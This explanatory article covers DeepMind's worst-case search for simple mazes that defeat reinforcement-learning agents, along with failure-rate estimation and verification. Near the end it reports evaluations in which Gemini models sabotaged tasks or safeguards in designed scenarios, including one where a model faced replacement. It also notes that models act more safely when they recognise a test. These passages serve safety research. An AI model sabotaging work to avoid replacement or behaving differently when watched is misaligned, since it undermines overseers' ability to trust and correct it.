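# Worst-case search for hidden failures in maze-navigating AI agents: the DeepMind study by Ruderman and colleagues

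## Why a good average score can hide complete failures

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes an environment and chooses actions. Some actions earn it a reward, which is a number, and training makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "carrot-and-stick approach" and credit it with programs that play Atari games, Go and Dota, and with robot arms that grasp new objects.

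Researchers usually judge an agent by its average score over many test runs. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues looked instead for the situations in which an agent does worst. Their agents navigated mazes about as well as people on average. The researchers searched over maze layouts and found surprisingly simple mazes in which such agents failed to find the goal at all.

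The paper comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Avraham Ruderman and Richard Everett are the first two of its eight authors, and the others are Hubert Soyer, Charles Beattie, Jonathan Uesato, Bristy Sikder, Ananya Kumar and Pushmeet Kohli. They first submitted it to the main programme of ICLR 2019, a leading machine-learning conference, which rejected it. The three reviewers rated it 5, 7 and 6, according to data that the GitHub user shaohua0116 (2018) collected from the conference's review website, OpenReview, in *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2019 OpenReview Data*. Its average of 6 was above the average for all submissions (5.15) but below the average for accepted ones (6.61). The decision was close, as the conference accepted a companion paper with three sixes, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018). Ruderman (2019) instead presented the maze study at the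 conference's Safe Machine Learning workshop on 6 May, under the paper's title. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, lists the talk under robustness, one of the workshop's three areas. DeepMind had already publicised the result on 28 March in a post by Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, which cites the paper as work from 2018.

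### The maze task

The agent starts somewhere in a three-dimensional maze and has to find a goal. The mazes are procedurally generated, which means that a program builds each one from rules and random numbers. The supply of mazes is practically endless, so an agent cannot do well by memorising a few.

The agent also doesn't get a map. It sees the maze in the first person, as a video game player does. The agent in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (2018) moved through mazes in the simulator DeepMind Lab, and its only inputs were this view and the last reward it had earned. Such an agent has to infer from the images where it is, which corridors it has already tried, and where the goal might still be.

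In their abstract, Ruderman and colleagues do not name the simulator or the agents, or give any scores. The simulator is probably DeepMind Lab. Beattie was first author of the paper that introduced it, and Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) had just trained agents on its mazes in *IMPALA*.

An episode is one run of the agent, from the start to the time limit. The environment setting is everything the experimenter fixes before the episode begins, which here mainly means the maze layout. Two episodes in the same maze can end differently. For instance, the agents of Espeholt and colleagues compute a probability for each action at each step and then draw one at random, so a second attempt may take a different turn at the first junction. Uesato and colleagues write *x* for the starting conditions, which a tester can choose, and *Z* for all the randomness in the agent and the environment, which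 the tester can neither control nor observe. In the maze task, *x* includes the layout.

### What "human-level" meant in 2018

Ruderman and colleagues chose this task because agents had recently reached "human-level average-case performance" on it, meaning their average score was comparable to the average human score.

*Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (2018) is a good example from the same year. Two professional game testers who already knew the tasks practised each navigation task for another 15 minutes, then recorded 15 consecutive 90-second runs. On the goal-finding task, they averaged 31, while the paper's agent, MERLIN, averaged 40 and a simpler agent averaged 24. In a larger environment, the testers averaged 19, MERLIN 24 and the simpler agent 11. MERLIN was therefore better than human at finding goals in the sense that its mean score beat that of two practised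 people.

Another convention expresses the agent's score on each task as a percentage of the average human score. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies this to DMLab-30, a suite of 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, and caps the score on each task at 100%. Without the cap, an agent with superhuman reaction times could make up for poor results on some tasks with very high scores on a few others. The best agent of Espeholt and colleagues reached 49.4% over the whole suite by this capped measure, although by 2018 agents had reached human level on particular tasks.

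Performance varied even among mazes. In *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a plain reinforcement learning agent trained for ten billion frames reached about 124% of the human score on the suite's small goal-finding mazes but 77% on the large ones.

The cap shows that people in the field already knew how an average can hide a weakness, but it works only between tasks. Within the maze task, an agent's score was still a mean over the mazes it happened to encounter, so a very good run in one maze could offset a complete failure in another.

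A later agent has since beaten these scores. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an agent called Dreamer scored 373 points on the small mazes after 100 million training steps. The IMPALA agent had scored 196 after the same number of steps, and 303 after a billion. Evaluation methods changed more slowly. *Beyond Value* (2022) still describes the typical evaluation as estimating a single quantity, the agent's expected score over a set of test scenarios.

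### Average case and worst case

Write J(m) for the agent's expected score in maze m. J(m) is itself an average, taken over many episodes in that one maze, because the agent and the environment behave partly at random. The two ways of judging an agent are then:

- average-case performance = the expected value of J(m) when m is drawn at random from a distribution D;
- worst-case performance = the minimum of J(m) over all mazes m in an allowed set M.

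In practice, the maze generator determines D. The average weights each maze by how often the generator produces it, so a rare maze has almost no effect. Frequency doesn't affect the minimum, so a maze that turns up once in a billion draws counts in full, provided that it belongs to M.

This makes worst-case performance a harsh standard that depends heavily on the choice of M. If M included a maze with the goal walled off, the minimum would be zero for every agent and human player, and nobody would learn anything from it. A low score in a huge, tangled maze would not be very informative either. The result that Ruderman and colleagues report is interesting largely because the mazes are simple, so maze difficulty does little to explain why an agent with a human-level average cannot find the goal.

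Suppose a hypothetical agent always fails in 1 maze in 1,000 and always succeeds in the rest. Its average-case success rate is 99.9%, but its worst-case success rate is 0%.

Suppose a tester runs this agent once in each of 500 random mazes. This is a realistic number, since Espeholt and colleagues used 500 test episodes per task. The chance that the sample contains no bad maze, and the tester sees a perfect score, is 0.999^500, or about 61%. In a further 30% of cases, the sample contains exactly one bad maze and the tester sees a score of 99.8%, which looks like bad luck.

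A failure might even be bad luck. Imagine a second agent that has no bad mazes but fails in any maze with probability 1 in 1,000. Like the first agent, it averages 99.9% and has a 61% chance of a perfect score on the 500 mazes. Yet its worst-case performance is 99.9%, while the first agent's is 0. A tester who runs each maze only once cannot tell the two agents apart. Rerunning the maze where the failure occurred would help, since the first agent would fail there every time and the second would almost certainly succeed, but a tester who looks only at the average has no particular reason to do that.

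A high average limits how common complete failures can be. If scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that averages 99.9% can always score zero in at most 1 maze in 1,000. A human-level average sets a much looser limit, because human players do not get full marks. The scores of 31 and 40 in the MERLIN comparison illustrate this. A hypothetical agent that scored 40 in 77.5% of mazes and zero in the rest would average 31, the same as the human players. Being "human-level on average" therefore does not rule out such failures, although there is no sign that any real agent was this lopsided, and anyone who looked through the individual runs would notice.

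A failure in 1 maze in 1,000 hardly matters in a game, but Kohli and colleagues have safety-critical uses in mind, where a single mistake can have severe consequences and even a very small failure probability is unacceptable. The figure also describes only how often the generator produces a bad maze, which may not match how often bad layouts occur in the places where people later use an agent. In a building that has the bad layout, the agent fails every time.

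### Training and testing on the same mazes

Ruderman and colleagues ask whether the distribution over environment settings contains "important biases", and whether these biases produce agents that fail in certain cases despite a high average score. This concern is more specific than bad luck in sampling.

A bias here is a lopsidedness in what the generator produces. Its designers wrote rules, and any set of rules favours some layouts over others. Imagine a generator that seldom puts the goal at the end of a long corridor. An agent that trains in its mazes gets little practice with long corridors, and may never learn to walk to the end of one. The test mazes then come from the same generator. Long corridors are just as scarce among them, so the missing skill costs the agent next to nothing, and its score stays high. The tester could draw more mazes, but they would have the same gap in them.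 (The corridor is invented. Which mazes actually defeated the agents, and why, are separate questions.)

The problem extends beyond mazes. Kohli and colleagues write that machine learning researchers usually train a system on one set of data and test it on another, which measures average performance but not the worst case. Their opening example is an image classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a sloth with more than 99% confidence. Changing each pixel by at most 0.0078, too little for a person to notice, makes the classifier label the photograph a race car with the same confidence.

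Someone had to alter the picture in the sloth example, but in the maze failures the agent gets an unaltered view of an ordinary-looking maze and still does not find the goal. Kohli and colleagues therefore treat them as natural failures, which can occur without an attacker. Random sampling almost never produces a maze with a high failure probability, so Ruderman and colleagues optimised the maze layout to find such failures.

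## How the search works and which mazes it found

A tester who wants the worst maze cannot try them all. A grid with just 100 places where a wall may or may not stand allows 2^100 layouts, or about 10^30. Kohli and colleagues instead describe a derivative-free optimisation that directly minimises the agent's expected reward. In other words, the tester looks for the maze m in M with the lowest J(m), and the only guide is the score the agent gets when it runs. A search of this kind usually goes as follows:

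1. Draw a batch of candidate mazes from the generator.
2. Run the trained agent for several episodes in each maze and average the scores. The agent does not learn from these episodes.
3. Keep the mazes with the lowest averages.
4. Make altered copies of them, for example by adding, removing or moving a wall, and discard any copy in which the agent could not reach the goal.
5. Run the agent in the copies and return to step 3, until the scores stop falling or the computing budget runs out.

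Neither the abstract by Ruderman and colleagues nor DeepMind's post specifies how the agents were trained, how the search altered the mazes, how many candidates, episodes and rounds it used, or when it stopped. They also omit exact failure probabilities, the size of the transfer effect, and any results for humans on the mazes the search found.

The search works better than drawing mazes at random because it alters them. Suppose an agent fails completely only in mazes with all of five particular features, and the generator gives a maze each feature independently with a probability of 10%. Random sampling produces such a maze about once in 100,000 draws. Now suppose that each feature alone also lowers the score a little. A tester can start from a maze with none of the features, redraw one of the five at random, keep the change only if the score falls, and repeat. If the scores are exact, it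 takes about 114 redraws on average to reach a maze with all five.

The saving depends on those partial effects. If the score stayed the same until all five features were present, the tester could not tell a maze with four of them from a maze with none. Uesato and colleagues faced this difficulty in their tests of driving and humanoid agents, where each episode was recorded only as a failure or not. Their humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely to give a search much guidance, so they trained a separate network to predict failures. Reward in a maze can fall more gradually, for instance if a slow route to the goal leaves less time to earn points.

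Small changes also keep most of what made the parent maze hard. ACCEL, a later method for training agents, likewise makes small edits to a maze to change its difficulty (Jiang, 2023).

### Why the search does without a gradient

Attacking an image classifier is easier than finding mazes where an agent fails. The classifier's output is a differentiable function of the pixel values, so a tester can compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change every pixel slightly at once to make a wrong label more likely.

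A maze layout cannot be changed gradually along a gradient, because a wall is either there or not. The layout also affects the score through a long chain of events. The simulator draws an image, the agent picks an action partly at random, and the simulator moves the agent and draws the next image, repeating until time runs out. A tester can run this chain as often as the budget allows but normally cannot differentiate it.

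Everett, the maze study's second author, worked around the first obstacle in a separate project at Oxford. In *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to compress worlds from a handcrafted generator into short lists of continuous numbers, which the tester can change to alter a world. The score still came from running the agents, so the researchers used two optimisers that don't need its derivative. CMA-ES samples a batch of points, then shifts and reshapes its sampling region towards the best ones. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses the model to choose the next point.

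### Keeping the goal within reach

A search that could place walls freely would soon wall off the goal and record a meaningless zero.

A standard path-finding algorithm can work out from a maze's layout, with little computation, whether any route connects the start to the goal and how long the shortest one is. The tester throws out a candidate maze if it has no route, or if the shortest route is too long to walk within the time limit.

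Many other environments have no such algorithm. Google Research's *PAIRED*, a method for training agents in environments that an adversary designs, uses regret instead. Regret is the gap between the best score achievable in an environment and the score the agent gets there. It is zero in a maze with a walled-off goal, where no agent can score, and high in a simple maze where the agent scores nothing. PAIRED estimates the best achievable score by running a second agent, the antagonist.

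That estimate would be too low if the two agents shared a weakness. Both would score zero in the simple maze, so the estimated regret would be zero even though the goal was easy to reach. Because Ruderman and colleagues found failures that different agents share, path-finding is the safer check for mazes.

### Bad mazes and bad luck

A search that picks the lowest of many noisy scores tends to pick mazes where the agent was unlucky. This is selection noise.

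For example, suppose a tester runs an agent for 10 episodes in each of 20 mazes, and its true success rate is 90% in every maze. The chance that the agent succeeds 7 or fewer times in at least one maze is still about 77%. If the tester picked out that maze and reported a success rate of 70%, the low rate would be due to chance, and the agent would succeed in about 90 of 100 new episodes there. The tester therefore has to test a chosen maze again and leave the episodes used to select it out of the final estimate.

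Repeated rounds make the problem worse. The chance that at least one of the 20 mazes shows 5 or fewer successes is 3%, but over ten rounds with 20 new mazes each, it rises to 28%. The noise also misdirects the search, because the tester may alter a maze that is no worse than the rest and discard a bad one in which the agent got lucky. Running more episodes per maze reduces both errors, but the same budget then covers fewer mazes.

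Luck is a much weaker explanation for complete failure. In the same example, the chance that the agent fails all ten episodes in at least one of the 20 mazes is about 1 in 500 million. But with only one episode per maze, the chance of at least one apparent complete failure is 88%.

Uesato and colleagues' search for failures stops at the first failed episode, which is enough to show that an agent can crash. Ruderman and colleagues make a claim about particular layouts, so they need to show that the agent fails repeatedly in the same maze.

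### What the search found

Kohli and colleagues illustrate the result with a histogram of mazes by failure probability, the chance that the agent fails in a given maze. Most mazes are at the low end, and a small fraction are close to 1. One accompanying drawing shows the agent getting through a complex maze, and another shows it failing in a very simple one.

The group of mazes with failure rates near 1 matters most. If the agent failed only by bad luck, the failure rates would form a single peak, so something about those layouts must stop the agent almost every time.

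The researchers then simplified the mazes by removing walls. According to Kohli and colleagues, the mazes "retain high failure probabilities even after many walls are removed". A natural way to do this is to take out one wall, run the agent again, leave the wall out if the agent still fails, since the failure didn't depend on it, and move on to the next. Programmers similarly cut down a file that crashes a program until only the part that causes the crash is left.

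Removing walls cannot block a route, so a solvable maze stays solvable, and the shortest path to the goal can get shorter but never longer. This rules out the most obvious explanation for a failure, that the route was too long or too intricate. Removing walls might still make the task harder for an agent that navigates by landmarks, since an open space has fewer of them.

A worst-case search can also lead to a complicated environment. In a racing game, Everett and colleagues found a track with many sharp, unexpected corners on which their agent consistently crashed and scored 0.13. The agent did best, scoring 0.99, on a plain, nearly rectangular track. Most people would expect this of driving. The maze results are more surprising because the agents got through complicated layouts but failed in simple ones.

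Average human scores do not show how people would do in the adversarial mazes. It is plausible to infer from the mazes' simplicity that people would find the goal, but a reader looking at a floor plan sees the whole maze at once, while the agent sees only what is in front of it. A fair test would give people the same first-person view and time limit as the agent.

### The same mazes and other agents

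Ruderman and colleagues also report that the failures transfer "between different agents and even significantly different architectures", meaning that a maze found by testing one agent can also defeat another. An architecture is the design of an agent's neural network, such as how many layers it has and whether it includes a memory.

To test whether failures transfer between agents, a researcher searches for mazes with agent A, then runs agent B in them without searching again. The right baseline is B's failure rate in random mazes. If B fails in 1% of its episodes in random mazes and 30% in the mazes found with A, the failures have transferred to some extent, even if A fails there 95% of the time. A 95% failure rate for B would also be called transfer, but it would be much stronger evidence of a shared weakness.

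Transfer is good evidence against selection noise, because B's episodes are new and any bad luck A had during the search cannot affect them. It is also evidence that the search didn't just exploit a quirk in one network, since a different network would be unlikely to share that quirk by chance.

However, a failure may also transfer between agents because the maze is very hard. A and B would both fail such a maze, and most people probably would too. But if several agents fail a simple maze, they may well share a weakness, perhaps because they trained on similar mazes. If only one agent fails it, the cause might be a fluke of that agent's training.

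If failures transfer strongly between agents, a tester can use an agent that takes little compute to run to search for mazes that cause failures, then try those mazes on an agent that takes much more. An attacker could use the same method against an agent they have no access to.

### Did the researchers rig the maze?

One objection is that anyone who controls the environment can make an agent fail, so the failure proves little. The researcher Adam Gleave raised a version of it on AXRP (2020), a podcast about AI safety research, when he discussed earlier attacks that added noise to the images reinforcement learning agents received. He said that an attacker does not normally have such control over a robot's sensors, and that with it "there's much easier ways of breaking the robot". Gleave therefore limited the adversary in his own experiments to another agent in the same environment, with the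 same set of actions as its victim, and the victims still failed in surprising ways.

In the maze search, the tester can only choose the layout before the episode begins. The agent sees the maze accurately, and the walls don't move. Buildings also differ in layout without anyone tampering with them. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) call changes to the environment itself "natural in embodied scenarios", that is, for agents that act through a body, and note that few robustness studies consider them.

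Failures are also unambiguous in a simulated maze, because the simulator records whether the agent reached the goal. With freely altered images, as Uesato and colleagues point out, a person has to decide the correct label.

But choosing among 10^30 layouts still gives the search a great deal of power, and a low score can reflect the environment more than the agent. In another experiment by Everett and colleagues, four agents gathered resources that grew back faster when other resources were nearby. The search cut their average reward from 0.61 to 0.05 by spreading the resources out, which slowed their regrowth. Even a perfect player would earn less in such a layout, so much of the drop may not reflect how well the agents played.

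This criticism mostly does not apply to the simple mazes. The agent can reach the goal, so a competent player could still score well. A simple maze also leaves less room for an elaborate trap. On the grid with 100 possible wall positions, only about 75 million of the 10^30 possible layouts have exactly five walls. If the tester had tailored a maze to the peculiarities of one agent, that maze should not defeat agents with a different architecture.

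A critic can still object that the mazes are unlike anything the agents trained on. Uesato and colleagues avoid this objection in their own tests by searching only within the training distribution. In the maze study, removing walls may take the mazes outside the training distribution, because a generator that always builds dense mazes would never produce a nearly empty one. The original adversarial mazes are therefore better evidence that agents fail in the kind of maze they trained for, provided the generator could have produced them, while the stripped-down versions are better evidence that the failures are not due to difficulty.

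## What a found failure proves, and how often failures occur

Anyone with the agent and the layout of an adversarial maze can easily check the failure by running the agent there. But people may want to draw conclusions from it that go well beyond that one maze.

Write f\*(x) for the probability that an agent fails from starting conditions x. There are three claims to keep apart:

- existence: f\*(x) is high for at least one allowed x;
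- frequency: the failure rate p, which is the average of f\*(x) when x is drawn at random, has a particular value;
- absence: f\*(x) is zero, or below some agreed limit, for every allowed x.

Worst-case search can show that failures exist, but not how often they occur. On the grid with 100 possible walls, if the generator produced every layout equally often, one maze in which the agent always fails would add only about 10^-30 to the failure rate. The rate is substantial only if the agent also fails in a great many similar mazes, and the search doesn't count those. The search's hit rate isn't a measure of the failure rate either, because failures in 40 of the last 50 mazes tried would mostly reflect how well the search has homed in on bad mazes.

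Random testing is better suited to estimating how often failures occur. If an agent completes n random episodes without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate p is below about 3/n, because an agent with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing them all without failing. When failures have to be very rare, this takes a very large number of episodes. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company that considers one at-fault accident worse than the loss of 100 million faultless miles. The company should only deploy a car that crashes less than once in 100 million miles, and by the 3/n rule it would need about 300 million test miles without a crash to be confident of that. Even then, the car could still crash every time at a particular junction.

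### When a search finds nothing

A search may find no failures because there are none or because the search is bad. Kohli and colleagues report that many image classifiers seemed robust against weak attacks but had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones.

Uesato and colleagues had the same problem with agents. One of their simpler searches reran each trained agent from the starting conditions in which it had failed during training. The search found no failures in the driving agents or in one of the five humanoid agents, although random testing showed that all of these agents do fail. The agents had learned to cope with those starting conditions but could still fail from others.

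To show that an agent has no failures, a tester needs a proof that covers every allowed case. In *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (2019), an interview by Wiblin and Harris, Kohli says the aim is to verify a system's behaviour with a formal mathematical argument, not just a statistical one.

One technique is interval bound propagation. For an image classifier, the verifier starts with a range for each pixel that covers every change an attacker may make. It then works through the network layer by layer, computing a range that is certain to contain each value in the network. If the range for the "sloth" score lies entirely above the range for every other label's score, no allowed change can make the classifier give a different answer.

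These ranges can be wider than necessary. Suppose two units in a network always have the same value, between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one value from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that only tracks ranges calculates a range of -1 to 1, so it cannot prove that the result stays below 0.5. Kohli and colleagues use a method with tighter bounds but call it "sound but incomplete", meaning that its proofs are valid but it cannot prove every true property. Therefore, neither a failed proof nor a failed search shows whether a failure exists.

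Kohli and colleagues also acknowledge that verification does not scale easily to modern networks, and their worked examples are image classifiers. A maze agent would be harder to verify, because each action changes the next image and the proof would have to follow this chain for a whole episode. An agent that picks its actions at random may also have a tiny chance of running out of time in almost any maze. For such an agent, a proof could at most show that the probability of failure stays below some limit in every allowed maze.

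### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues wanted to find failures quickly and estimate how often they occur. They tested five agents in each of two simulators. In the driving task, x is the shape of a randomly generated track, and any collision with a wall counts as a catastrophic failure. In the humanoid task, x is the starting pose of a simulated body that has to stay standing, and the agent fails if the head drops below 0.7 metres.

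Their failure-predicting network, f(x), estimates f\*(x) without running the agent. It takes far less computation than an episode, so a tester can use it to screen thousands of starting conditions.

Training the network is the hard part because the finished humanoid agents rarely fall. Each agent trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes. If the researchers had run a finished agent for the same number of episodes, they would typically have seen about three falls, far too few to train the network.

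They therefore used records from the agent's training, when it was weaker and fell more often. Each record contains the starting conditions, whether the agent failed, and a description θ of the agent at the time, including how far its training had progressed. The researchers left out records from the earliest stage of training, when the agent failed very often.

A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose f\*(x, θ) = g(x)h(θ), where g measures how dangerous the starting conditions x are and h measures how failure-prone version θ of the agent is. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, the network gets examples of failure 100 times as fast and can learn g from them. It may get h badly wrong for the final agent, but that error multiplies every prediction by the same factor, so the ranking of starting conditions stays the same.

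The separation is less clear in real agents, and the method relies on early and late versions of an agent failing in related ways. If an agent developed a new weakness near the end of training, the network would have few examples of it.

To find a failure, the tester draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, runs the agent only in the one with the highest predicted failure probability, and repeats this with a new batch until the agent fails. For the median driving agent, this search took an expected 5 episodes to find a first failure, against 1,000 for random testing. For the median humanoid agent, it took 33, against 110,000. Random testing needed 77 hours of computing time to make the humanoid fall. The guided search needed 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network.

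### From hard cases back to a failure rate

The guided search cannot give the failure rate directly, since it runs the agent only in cases that look hard. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester picks hard cases more often than they naturally occur, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If P(x) is the original probability density of x and Q(x) is the density with which the tester picks it, the estimate from n episodes is

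p̂ = (1/n) Σ C·P(x)/Q(x),

where C is 1 if the episode ended in failure and 0 if it did not.

Uesato and colleagues prove that this estimate varies least when Q(x) is proportional to √f\*(x) · P(x). Since f\* is unknown, they use the network's prediction f instead. The tester draws x from the original distribution P and keeps it with probability √f(x). The kept samples then follow a distribution proportional to √f(x) · P(x), and the tester doesn't need a formula for P.

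For example, suppose 90% of tracks are easy and 10% are hard, and an agent crashes 1% of the time on easy tracks and 81% of the time on hard ones. Its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 9%. The square roots of the two crash probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each by how common that kind of track is gives weights of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for easy tracks and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for hard ones, so the tester picks each kind half the time.

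The agent now crashes in 41% of the test episodes. But a crash on an easy track has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a crash on a hard track has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The expected estimate is 0.5 × 0.01 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.81 × 0.2, which is 9% again. The tester would need about 3.4 times as many episodes with random testing to get the same precision.

In this example, picking tracks in proportion to f\* itself, without the square root, would make the estimate exactly as noisy as under random testing. The tester would pick easy tracks only 10% of the time, so each of the rare crashes there would have a weight of 9. The square root matters because the outcome is partly random. If x alone determined whether the agent failed, f\* would always be 0 or 1, and taking the square root would change nothing.

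The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions of the test, if the tester has some chance of picking every x that can occur and lead to a failure. The network doesn't have to be accurate, because the weights correct for whatever Q the tester used. But if the network gives zero probability to conditions in which the agent can fail, the tester never sees those failures and the estimate is too low on average.

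An unbiased estimate is correct on average, but nearly every individual estimate can still be too low. Suppose half of an agent's failures happen on a kind of track that the network wrongly considers safe, so the tester picks that kind only once in a million episodes. A test of 1,000 episodes will almost certainly miss these tracks and report about half the true failure rate. In about one in 1,000 such tests, one of these tracks turns up, and its enormous weight makes the estimate hundreds of times too high.

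To check for such problems, Uesato and colleagues first measured the true failure rates by random testing, with 5 million episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. They then counted how many episodes each method needed to get within a factor of 3 of the true rate with 95% confidence. In driving, importance sampling needed 750 episodes, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000, compared with 510,000. Estimating how often the humanoid falls took about 450 times as many episodes as finding one fall, even with importance sampling.

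The researchers take these results as evidence that the network did not overlook any large group of failures, because overlooking one would have made the estimates vary wildly. This is convincing for failures common enough to show up in 20 million random episodes. A much rarer failure would hardly affect the failure rate, but it would still disprove a claim that no such failures exist.

Better estimates also help developers decide which agent to use. Uesato and colleagues saved 50 versions of a humanoid agent during training and tried to pick the most reliable. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. In the workshop version of their study, the median run with random testing picked an agent that fails once in 30,000 episodes, while the median run with importance sampling picked one that fails once in 100,000. The last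 agent saved during training failed once in 50,000, so a developer would have done better to use that one than to choose by random testing.

These failure rates are rough because the researchers checked each version with 160,000 episodes, and an agent that fails once in 100,000 would be expected to fail only 1.6 times in that many. Still, all five runs with importance sampling picked a more robust version than any of the five with random testing.

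### Building a maze or choosing from a sample

Only the driving and humanoid study by Uesato and colleagues can give a failure rate, because it picks its hard cases from the original distribution, while the maze search builds its own mazes. To reweight an adversarial maze in the same way, a tester would need to know how likely the generator was to produce it and how likely the search was to reach it. The first probability may be zero, since edits can lead to a maze the generator never produces. The second is very hard to compute because it depends on a long series of edits and noisy scores.

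A search that only chooses from random samples can miss very rare failures. Finding a humanoid failure took about 33 batches of 10,000 poses, or 330,000 poses. If one pose in a billion triggered a particular failure, a sample of that size would have about a 0.03% chance of including it. A search that builds its own cases through small edits, like the maze search, might still find it.

### Football agents and language models

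Later researchers have used both approaches on more capable systems. In the doctoral thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) searched for many different failures instead of a single worst case. One target was TiZero, an agent that plays simulated eleven-a-side football and had outperformed earlier methods by a wide margin. The search groups situations into 160 cells by the ball's position on the pitch. For each cell, it moves the players and the ball slightly and keeps the situation in which TiZero does worst compared with another agent, such as an earlier version of itself. This comparison estimates TiZero's regret.

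In random situations, TiZero was slightly better on average than these other players. Yet in around 90% of the situations that the search produced, a weaker player outperformed it. TiZero shot into its own goal, passed to teammates who were clearly offside, and let a slow-running opponent get past three defenders. These examples show that such failures exist. The 90% covers only situations the search selected, so it does not show how often TiZero blunders in a normal match. Each regret estimate also averages only four repetitions, so luck may explain part of the figure.

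Samvelyan used the same kind of search on language models, with a grid of prompts sorted by type of harm and style of attack. One language model rewrites the prompts, and another judges which version gets the less safe answer. More than 90% of the resulting prompts succeeded against each model tested, including versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Because the search selected these attacks, their success rate doesn't measure how often the models give unsafe answers in ordinary use. The categories are fixed in advance, so the search may miss other kinds of attack.

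The frequency of failures matters for language models because so many people use them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with more than a billion users running agents, even a failure probability of one in a billion can produce many failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare failures from small tests. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each test query, then extrapolated from the ten riskiest queries to a larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones.

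Researchers have also applied importance sampling to language models, where it has the same weakness. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that it beat random sampling on small language models. But according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero.

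How often an AI agent fails in a test depends on the scenarios chosen. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026), in *Gram*, tested whether Google's Gemini models sabotage their tasks or safeguards in 17 simulated scenarios. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. Because the researchers designed the scenarios to give the models an incentive for sabotage, this result does not mean that Gemini sabotages 2–3% of real tasks.

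The rate also depends on how the test is run. In Gram, another AI system simulates the agent's surroundings. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post about the research, explains that the 2–3% comes from runs in which this system did not try to provoke misbehaviour. When it did, the rate rose to as much as 8%. In one scenario, a Gemini model had to summarise a spreadsheet that recommended replacing the model. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%.

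The same post describes a second set of tests, in which models worked on real internal code and had opportunities to weaken safeguards. No Gemini model covertly did so without added prompts that gave it a hidden goal or encouraged it to act more independently. To check that their tests could detect sabotage, the researchers prompted a Gemini model to pursue a hidden goal and act more independently, and it sabotaged the code more often in every test. This makes the negative result more informative, because a test that never detects sabotage would also give a negative result. A maze tester could similarly train an agent with a known weakness and check that the search finds it.

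Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, likewise found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four frontier models. Like an unsuccessful maze search, such results cannot prove that failures are absent. Gemini models also sometimes identify a scenario as a test and usually act more safely when they do, so a model may pass a test and still misbehave in real use.

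## Why the agents failed, and whether training on the failures helps

Ruderman and colleagues suspect that the maze generator is biased and that training on its mazes left gaps in what their agents learned. They raise this as a question and do not identify in their abstract which feature of the mazes caused the failures.

Their results fit the explanation. Random sampling almost never produces the mazes where the agents fail, so the agents must have had little practice in them. Agents with different architectures also fail in the same mazes, as one would expect if their training had the same gaps.

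But the rarity of the failures is weaker evidence about their cause than it seems. An agent that often failed in common mazes would not have a human-level average, so a researcher who picks agents with high averages will mostly find failures in uncommon mazes, whatever the cause. Agents with different architectures may also share a limitation, such as a memory too short to keep track of the corridors they have tried.

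A hypothetical example shows how a biased generator could lead to failures in simple mazes. Suppose that no training maze contains a loop, so every wall connects to the outer wall. An agent that always follows the wall on its left will pass through every corridor and eventually reach the goal, so it has little reason to learn another method. Removing a few walls makes the maze simpler but may leave other walls standing alone. A wall-following agent that starts beside one of these will circle it until time runs out, even if the goal is a few steps away.

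To test whether the agent failed from lack of practice, a researcher could make the generator produce more mazes of the failing kind and train a new agent with the same architecture on them. If the new agent solves these mazes, lack of practice was probably the cause. If it still fails after plenty of practice, the architecture or the training method is a more likely cause.

Both causes show up in *Beyond Specialization* (2026), a study of robot navigation with a laser range sensor. The researchers compared agents trained on maps from a single generator with an agent trained on maps from all of them. The agent with mixed training had the highest average success rate, and it did better in mazes than the agent trained only in mazes. But it ran out of time in 19.1% of maze runs. It had no memory and received only laser readings and a few numbers, so it could not plan a long detour around a blocked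 path. When the researchers also gave an agent directions from a path-finding algorithm, its success rate in mazes rose from 70.3% to 98.8%, so lack of practice did not explain all the failures.

### Memorised mazes and unused maps

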